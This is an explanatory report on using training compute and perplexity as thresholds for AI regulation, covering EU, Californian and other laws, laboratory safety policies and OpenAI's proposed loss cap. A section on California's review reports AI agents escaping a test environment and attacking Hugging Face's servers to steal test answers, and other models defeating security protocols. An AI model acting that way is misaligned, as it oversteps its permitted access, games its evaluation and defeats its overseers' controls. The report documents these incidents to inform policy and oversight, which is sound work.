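# Perplexity thresholds and compute thresholds as triggers for AI governance

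## What the two measures are and what a trigger does

Developers release new AI models every few months, and many need no special attention. A regulator who wants the risky ones tested, or a laboratory that has promised to test its own, needs a number to decide which models to examine more closely. Lawmakers and AI companies already use training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) as a basis for limits that all the leading laboratories would share.

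### How developers build a model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, or a bracket in a line of code. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed list, which differs between model families. The model then assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far.

Training starts with pretraining, which Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*. The developer starts with a model whose weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. The developer then runs a sequence of tokens through the model, compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens that came next, and adjusts the weights to make the true sequence more likely. Repeating this many times over a very large body of data produces a base model, which continues text well but is not yet an assistant.

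Everything after that is post-training. It usually includes fine-tuning on worked examples and then reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer rewards the model for outputs that score well on tasks, such as code that passes its tests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says RL teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants, among other things (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to OpenAI's proposal). Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. A third layer, the harness, is the software around the finished model that lets it apply that knowledge.

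Total training compute covers both pretraining and post-training, while perplexity describes only the base model.

### Training compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training. It is easy to confuse with chip speed, which engineers measure in operations per second and often abbreviate in nearly the same way.

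A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips would take about 116 days. The total is the same in both cases, and a compute threshold applies to that total regardless of how fast a developer trains or how many chips it uses.

Compute measures the effort put into training a model. Two developers can use the same number of FLOP and end up with very different models if only one of them has well-chosen data and an efficient design.

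### Loss and perplexity

A developer needs held-out data, meaning text kept out of training, to measure how well its base model predicts text. Otherwise the model could score well by having memorised the test. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, OpenAI scored 13 of its base models on one fixed held-out set drawn from its own code.

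The scoring works token by token. The evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, takes the natural logarithm, and reverses the sign. A probability of 1 gives a penalty of zero, and smaller probabilities give larger penalties. The average over all the tokens is the pretraining loss. For a text of T tokens, where p_t is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position t:

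Loss = −(1/T) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_T)

Perplexity = e^Loss

Raschka illustrates the method with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that, after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 1/8, then "like" 1/4, then "chocolate" 1/2. The penalties are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average, the loss, is 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

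Researchers also call the loss "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity". The values below assume natural logarithms. The third column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, which equals one divided by the perplexity.

| Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.986 | about 2.7 | 37% | 1.42 |
| 0.761 | about 2.1 | 47% | 1.10 |
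| 0.693 | 2.0 | 50% | 1.00 |

The first two rows are close to figures that OpenAI has published. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German report on the essay, gives those figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 for a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics. The difference between a fluent chatbot and a model that does new mathematics is therefore about ten percentage points of average probability. A rule written in these units has to specify its numbers to two or three decimal places.

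A perplexity trigger also has to name the right quantity. Press coverage has reported OpenAI's loss figures as perplexity scores. For example, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes perplexity falling from about 0.99 to under 0.8. Perplexity can't fall below 1, because probabilities never exceed 1, so a rule that banned models with a perplexity below 0.8 would ban nothing. The base of the logarithm also matters. A loss of 0.986 converts to a perplexity of about 2.7 with natural logarithms, but mistaking it for a value in bits would give about 2.0.

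The last column of the table shows why Pachocki treats a predictor and a compressor as the same thing. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty for a token is the minimum number of bits needed to encode it for a recipient who has the same model. Greene notes that standard coding methods come within a couple of bits of that minimum over a long text. If two models share a tokenizer, the one with a loss of 0.761 can therefore compress a file to about 23 per cent less than the size the one with a loss of 0.986 can achieve.

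### One process, seen from both ends

Compute and loss are not rivals in the sense of measuring two unrelated things. Developers have found that, as they add compute and keep their methods the same, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law, and its basic form is short:

L = E + aC^(-b)

L is the loss, an outcome of training, and C is the compute, an input to it. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know for certain which name a novelist will give the next character. Researchers fit the positive constants a and b to the results of smaller training runs. The loss equals E plus a remainder that shrinks as compute grows.

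In an invented example, the floor E is 0.50, b is 0.15, and a is set so that 10^24 FLOP gives a loss of 1.00. Ten times as much compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor from 0.50 to about 0.35, for a total loss of 0.85. The next two tenfold increases bring the loss to 0.75 and then 0.68, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

The floor matters a great deal to anyone setting a limit in units of loss, because equal reductions in loss take increasingly large multiples of compute as loss approaches the floor. In the same example, a developer needs about nine times the compute to go from 0.85 to 0.75, and about thirty times to go from 0.75 to 0.65. Nobody knows where the real floor lies. KIberblick reports that Pachocki concedes this and adds that a small improvement close to the floor would correspond to a large jump.

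The formula holds only for a given set of methods and kind of data. When researchers find a better design or better training text, the constants change and the whole curve moves down, so the same compute gives a lower loss. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka would have liked to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from using more compute and how much from better methods.

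### Triggers and caps

A value on either scale can serve as a trigger or a cap. A trigger is a measured value at which a duty begins. A developer whose model passes it must do something, such as test the model or report it to an authority, but may carry on. The compute thresholds in existing laws are triggers. A cap is a value that a developer may not pass until a stated condition is met.

Pachocki proposed a shared cap that developers would promise not to exceed until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools for watching it, such as a successor to today's monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Pachocki's essay gives no level or start date for the first cap, as Stanciuc points out.

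A cap needs a more reliable threshold than a trigger does. If a trigger fires on a harmless model, the developer loses some weeks and some money on tests. If a cap applies to a harmless model, the work stops, and the company has far more reason to look for a way round the rule. A cap also needs a condition for lifting it, and "understanding AI behaviour" is much harder to put into a rule than a loss of 0.75. A duty to test before release can wait until training is over, but a cap is useless unless the developer knows that the limit is near before crossing it.

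A smaller problem is that drafters could get the direction of a threshold wrong. A model passes a compute threshold by going above it and a perplexity threshold by going below it.

### Five tests for a measure

Whichever job the number does, five tests apply to it.

A trigger has to catch dangerous models. A compute threshold can miss them when developers become more efficient. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many of them far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. These included models that advanced the frontier, which a trigger at 10^26 FLOP would have missed. A perplexity threshold can miss dangerous models because of post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss,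 but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index that combines a finished model's results on many tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. No loss threshold could have separated the two models. These examples show general capability, which is not the same as danger, but a measure that misses general capability will have trouble detecting danger.

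A trigger has to spare harmless models, or at least less capable ones. Kaplan's example is GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains. A rule-maker can always catch more models by moving the threshold, but this also burdens more harmless ones. To catch more dangerous models and burden fewer harmless ones, the rule-maker needs a better measure.

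A trigger needs a number that is available in time to act on. Developers budget compute before a training run begins, so they have a fair estimate on the first day. Loss takes longer, but they can measure it at intervals during pretraining and project it from smaller runs. Kaplan criticizes loss as the basis for a limit but calls it an excellent research tool, because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Developers can calculate a capability index only once they have a model that can take the tests.

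Someone other than the developer has to be able to check a trigger. Compute leaves traces outside the training code, in chips, electricity and cloud bills. Loss can only be measured by running a particular base model on a particular text, so an inspector needs access to both. Scores also shift with the tokenizer, the training method and the data, which makes them hard to compare or regulate across companies, an objection raised in the newsletter article *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). A developer could also exploit the definition of perplexity. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, imagines a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, which makes the penalty, and therefore the perplexity, infinite, however capable the model is.

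Finally, a threshold has to keep its meaning for as long as the law or agreement is in force. A fixed amount of compute produces a better model each year as methods improve. For this reason, one METR employee, speaking personally, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" in a comment reprinted in Don't Worry About the Vase. But models at a fixed perplexity also become more capable as post-training improves. Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and estimated that capability at the same perplexity rose by 6.9 index points a year, about half as fast as the best such models were improving overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading laboratories' closed models, especially under a cap that left post-training as one of the few ways to make progress.

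## What existing compute thresholds require

Legislators adopted the current compute thresholds between 2024 and 2026, mainly at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in the American states. The EU threshold is also more flexible than California's. The European Commission can apply the associated requirements to a model below 10^25 FLOP, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue for an exemption, while California's law allows neither.

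### Where the 10^26 figure came from

President Joe Biden set the US threshold in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. It was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, a temporary figure until the Commerce Department settled on better technical conditions. A company training a model with more compute than that, or planning to, had to tell the government about the work, the security around it and who held the model's weights. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. No publicly known model had used that much compute when Biden signed the order, so the threshold was meant for the next generation of models.

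The order also set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Reporting for these models began at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure, probably because a specialised biology model can be dangerous at a size where a chatbot would be unremarkable.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the reporting duty lapsed. California's legislature had already used the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold and the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" but omits the separate threshold for biology models.

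### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places light duties on all general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) and heavier duties on those "with systemic risk". Each group has its own compute threshold.

The lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, appears in guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, not in the Act. The Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* states that a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. The figure is indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even at 10^24 FLOP, because it lacks the generality that the Act requires. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

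The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, classes a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to establish with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models of the day, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

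Cumulative compute covers post-training as well as pretraining. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's summary, the total for a distilled model, meaning a smaller one trained on a larger one's outputs, includes the compute that went into the larger one. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

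Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can begin before the model exists.

The provider can attach an argument that its model is an exceptional case and poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof and must supply evidence, such as benchmark results showing that the model falls well short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. This option suits a developer that used a lot of compute to train a mediocre model, but it is of little use to one whose model is highly capable and, in the company's view, well guarded, because the presumption concerns the model's capabilities.

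The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which cover the number of parameters (weights), the quality or size of the data set, training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and its reach. The Act presumes a large reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

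Providers of models in the systemic-risk class must evaluate and adversarially test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. They do not need permission to train or release a model. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the provision on showing compliance, which lets providers rely on an approved code of practice until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

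The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

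Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It can do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act. The Commission lists the 10^25 figure as under review. The wording of Article 51 would also allow it to add a measure such as pretraining loss to the indicators of high-impact capability.

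### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it defines frontier models as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. "Foundation model" is close in meaning to the EU's "general-purpose model". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 5 × 10^25 for post-training, the finished model exceeds the threshold, although neither stage would have reached it alone.

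A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving its intended uses, its restrictions and some basic facts. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

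Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must use it to define the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to explain how they test for these thresholds, what protections they apply, how they use outside assessors and how they secure the weights. The framework must also cover models used only internally. Developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in the transparency report and send the Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

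Compute and revenue determine which companies must publish a framework. Each company, rather than the state, then decides what level of capability counts as dangerous, and the law requires the company to follow the framework it has published.

SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU's rebuttal procedure, so a developer can contest only the compute calculation. A frontier model that performs poorly carries the same duties as a strong one, and officials cannot designate a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that the legislature gave up some flexibility to address opponents' concerns. It dropped foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers, and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. That left a yearly report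 to the legislature in which the Department of Technology recommends changes.

The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

### New York and Illinois

California's structure spread quickly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

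New York's RAISE Act began with a wider definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models above 10^26 operations that had also cost more than $100 million in compute, plus models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Later amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, at 72 hours according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). It adds that both laws place duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power.

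Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and follows the Californian pattern, but it adds yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require them. California's legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53. The audits make crossing the threshold more expensive, since auditing a harmless model costs far more than producing an unnecessary transparency report.

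Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would set its threshold by spending instead of compute. It would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. A spending test is easy to check against a company's accounts, but a developer that spends less because it is efficient would count as less risky. The foundation is concerned that every new definition forces developers to follow another set of rules, and it recommends that states keep to shared national and international standards.

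The EU Act, SB 53 and the revoked order differ most in who can move a model, or the line itself:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biology models |
| Further test for heavier duties | None | Revenue above $500 million | None |
| A capable model below the line | The Commission can designate it | Outside the law | Outside the order |
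| A weak model above the line | The provider can argue for release | No procedure | No procedure |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, by delegated act | The legislature | The Commerce Department |

### What the laboratories promised

Companies wrote compute triggers into their own safety policies before any legislature wrote them into law. Legislatures set fixed totals, but the companies measured the increase in compute since the last model they had tested. They measured it in effective compute, which adjusts training compute to account for better methods.

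Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from post-training and better tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, called for tests after every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase, and also after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If effective compute had grown a hundredfold, the compute triggers alone would have led to six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

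Setting a maximum increase in effective compute between tests limits how far a model can develop untested. Anthropic combined a fourfold interval with a safety buffer. It set the warning level in its tests low enough that a model just below it should need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous, so the next round of tests would come before then. This depended on capability rising fairly smoothly with effective compute, and on Anthropic being able to calculate effective compute.

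All three companies later moved away from the multiples. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the factor of four but made it one of two grounds for a full assessment, the other being six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. The third version of its policy, from February 2026, switched to risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in April 2025. Its rewritten framework covered every frontier model it planned to release, as well as agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced what its systems could do. In its 2025 revisions, Google DeepMind committed to testing its most powerful models regularly, with further tests when a model showed an exceptional jump in capability.

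The companies thus replaced a compute multiple with triggers based on the calendar, release decisions and their own judgement of what counts as a large advance. The new triggers cover models that improve through post-training, which a compute multiple can miss. But an outsider could in principle have checked whether a company tested its model after a doubling of compute, and it is much harder to dispute whether an advance was "substantial". SB 53 makes up for part of this loss by requiring large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, follow them, and explain any material change within 30 days.

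### How many models are above the lines

Nobody outside the companies and the regulators has a firm count of the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI identified more than 30 in June 2025. In April 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor's blog, reported that Epoch AI's public database contained only 12 notable models above that level. The blog may have counted a narrower category or made a mistake. The higher figure is the better guide, and it is a minimum because it is more than a year old.

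The number of models above 10^26 FLOPs is even less certain. Epoch AI's 2025 estimates placed xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 over that line, but outsiders have to infer training compute from hints about hardware and training time. The best recent evidence came from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26. ifeng's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, notes that the leading laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in publishing them.

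A public register of models would help. The EU Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. SB 53 requires no such list, and the transparency report it requires does not have to include the amount of compute.

### California's review and the Hugging Face incident

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. In *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department invited public comments until the start of June 2026. It must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The current compute threshold already fails to meet that standard, as the Claude models show.

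The law also requires the department to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and comments from industry, academics and others. The department should prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that let a developer know before training whether the law will cover it, and that outsiders can verify. These three criteria favour compute over perplexity, and any replacement for the 10^26 threshold would have to meet them nearly as well.

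*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Ziosi and others, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's risk management for years. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence when acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave the public exposed. On that view, if the threshold misses a model, lawmakers also lose evidence they could use to write the next law.

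In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. According to KQED, OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

California received no mandatory report of the hack. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. McCandlish takes this to mean the compute threshold, and blames reliance on 10^26 for leaving the incident outside the law. That is correct if the models were below that threshold, because SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with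 smaller models. However, Snow's quoted remark does not mention compute, and McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot know how much compute other developers use.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident offers another explanation, which would apply to a model of any size. Two of its four grounds require death or bodily injury, caused either by tampering with or theft of a model's weights or by loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in during a hacking test met none of these. The EU's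 code of practice is broader and sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier SB 1047. That bill defined safety incidents more broadly, but its compute threshold was also 10^26, so it would have helped only if OpenAI's models were above that threshold. A lower threshold, such as the 10^25 that Anthropic now proposes, would not by itself have made the hack reportable. The state would probably also have to change the definition of an incident.

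Newsom responded in September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols. On 18 November, the governor's office released the resulting report, which the state's Government Operations Agency produced with advice from four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's case, which is based on dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, and on a growing push by companies to have AI build its own successors.

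Beyond the definition of a frontier model, the report recommends that the state, not companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI developers. Independent assessors would test models during training and development as well as at deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and maintain verified procedures for shutting down a model, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

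As the governor's office describes them, none of these proposals depends on a specific FLOP count. Baseline standards for every developer would make the 10^26 FLOP threshold less important, since a company could no longer avoid all duties by staying under it. The stricter measures would still need a way to identify the models they cover. Training compute is a weak criterion for a cap on self-improvement, because a system that finds better training methods can produce a stronger successor with the same compute.

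## What Pachocki proposed

The laws described above impose duties based on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. In the essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed limits based on how well the model predicts. OpenAI also released loss figures for its models going back to GPT-3.5, which give competitors a clearer view of its position. Pachocki accepts this disadvantage because he considers shared safety measures urgent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for such measures in September.

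### The argument for perplexity

Pachocki thinks that training a compressor on a very large body of data produces the intelligence that most other AI techniques harness, even though AI development can look from a distance like ordinary software engineering, with a separate technique for each skill. 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report on the essay, adds that he sees reinforcement learning and other later methods as bringing out abilities already latent in the base model. On this account, anyone who wants early warning of new abilities should watch pretraining.

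Benchmarks are less useful for this because each one is informative only for a limited time. Running GPT-2 or GPT-3 on today's tests would reveal almost nothing, and by the time of GPT-4, models were getting close to full marks on the tests used for GPT-3. A limit defined by a benchmark score would need a new benchmark every few years. Loss stays usable for longer. OpenAI can compare GPT-3.5 with its newest model on the same held-out text, and Pachocki expects that comparison to remain informative.

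New abilities have also appeared as the loss fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, with a lower loss, could make good use of chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came when the loss fell below 0.8. 苏 (2026) adds in the Chinese report *OpenAI又想叫暂停* that OpenAI had not specially trained its model for the mathematics problems it began to solve at about 0.76. Pachocki takes this as a sign that the underlying model had improved.

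Finally, loss means the same thing whether people or AI models do the research. The number of researchers at a laboratory would no longer be a useful measure of progress once AI took over their work, but better predictions would still lower the loss. Pachocki therefore thinks that a measure based on perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence.

### OpenAI's loss figures

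OpenAI measured every model in the table on held-out code from its internal codebase. It did not state the base of the logarithm, so the perplexity column is calculated by assuming natural logarithms, as 日本時事新聞 does. The last column gives the labels from OpenAI's chart.

| Date | Model | Loss | Perplexity | OpenAI's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 | Fluent conversation |
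| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 | Improves by thinking before it answers |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | 2.48 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | 2.44 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 2.43 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 2.39 | Useful programmer |
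| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 2.33 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 2.29 | Cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 2.19 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 | |

GPT-5.2's loss was only 0.025 below that of GPT-4, which came out 33 months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 11 months after GPT-5.2, and its loss was 0.127 lower, about five times the fall in a third of the time. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the 13 public data points and put the break in February 2026. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it. The earlier line includes the large drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 the loss fell by only about 0.009 a year.

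Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, concludes from the flat stretch that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. A cap of 0.88 at the start of 2025 would have blocked only GPT-4.5 before February 2026. The series therefore gives some support to the idea that a lower loss brings new abilities, but no support to the idea that abilities stop improving when the loss stops falling.

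OpenAI also attached the labels after it knew what the models could do, so they need to be interpreted with some care. The Millennium Prize problem on the chart is probably the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, though the chart does not name it. OpenAI announced in September that an internal model much stronger than GPT-6 Astra had solved a version of it, with about 10,000 agents working together. Both a low loss and a great deal of computation at the time of use contributed to that result.

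Part of the curve's shape could come from the way OpenAI measured it. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability rises. Ivanov found some evidence against this in models with publicly available weights. Their perplexities on web text, code and miscellaneous data correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the estimated trend, but these were not OpenAI's models. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer that splits text into fewer, longer tokens tends to raise the loss per token, so an uncorrected change could hide some progress in the flat years. OpenAI also admits that the held-out data set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, and the acceleration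 is large enough to make that unlikely, but small differences between neighbouring models are less reliable.

Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a small part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. According to an OpenAI report of 18 November, which 日本時事新聞 describes, the staff who pretrained GPT-6 Astra said that all the ideas they considered important came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, staff reported developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and some researchers credited it with important insights.

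### Why 0.68 to 0.70

Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models enter the range from 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki does not know what these capabilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet.

The table shows why this range is a natural next step. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss falls by 0.067 and OpenAI's labels go from expert cybersecurity to research mathematics. Another fall of the same size would bring the loss to 0.694. The range corresponds to a perplexity of almost exactly 2, but the argument does not depend on that round number.

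That is more a guess about timing than a forecast of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a cap. The chart gives a rule-maker a reason to expect something new below 0.70, but it cannot show whether 0.72 is safe or whether 0.68 is much worse than 0.70.

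OpenAI could reach the range soon. 日本時事新聞 points out that the internal model's loss is only 0.032 above 0.70, while the loss fell by 0.045 in the two months between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. At the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to 2026, the internal model's successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. The estimate is based on five data points, so it could easily be wrong by months, and progress would slow if the floor were near.

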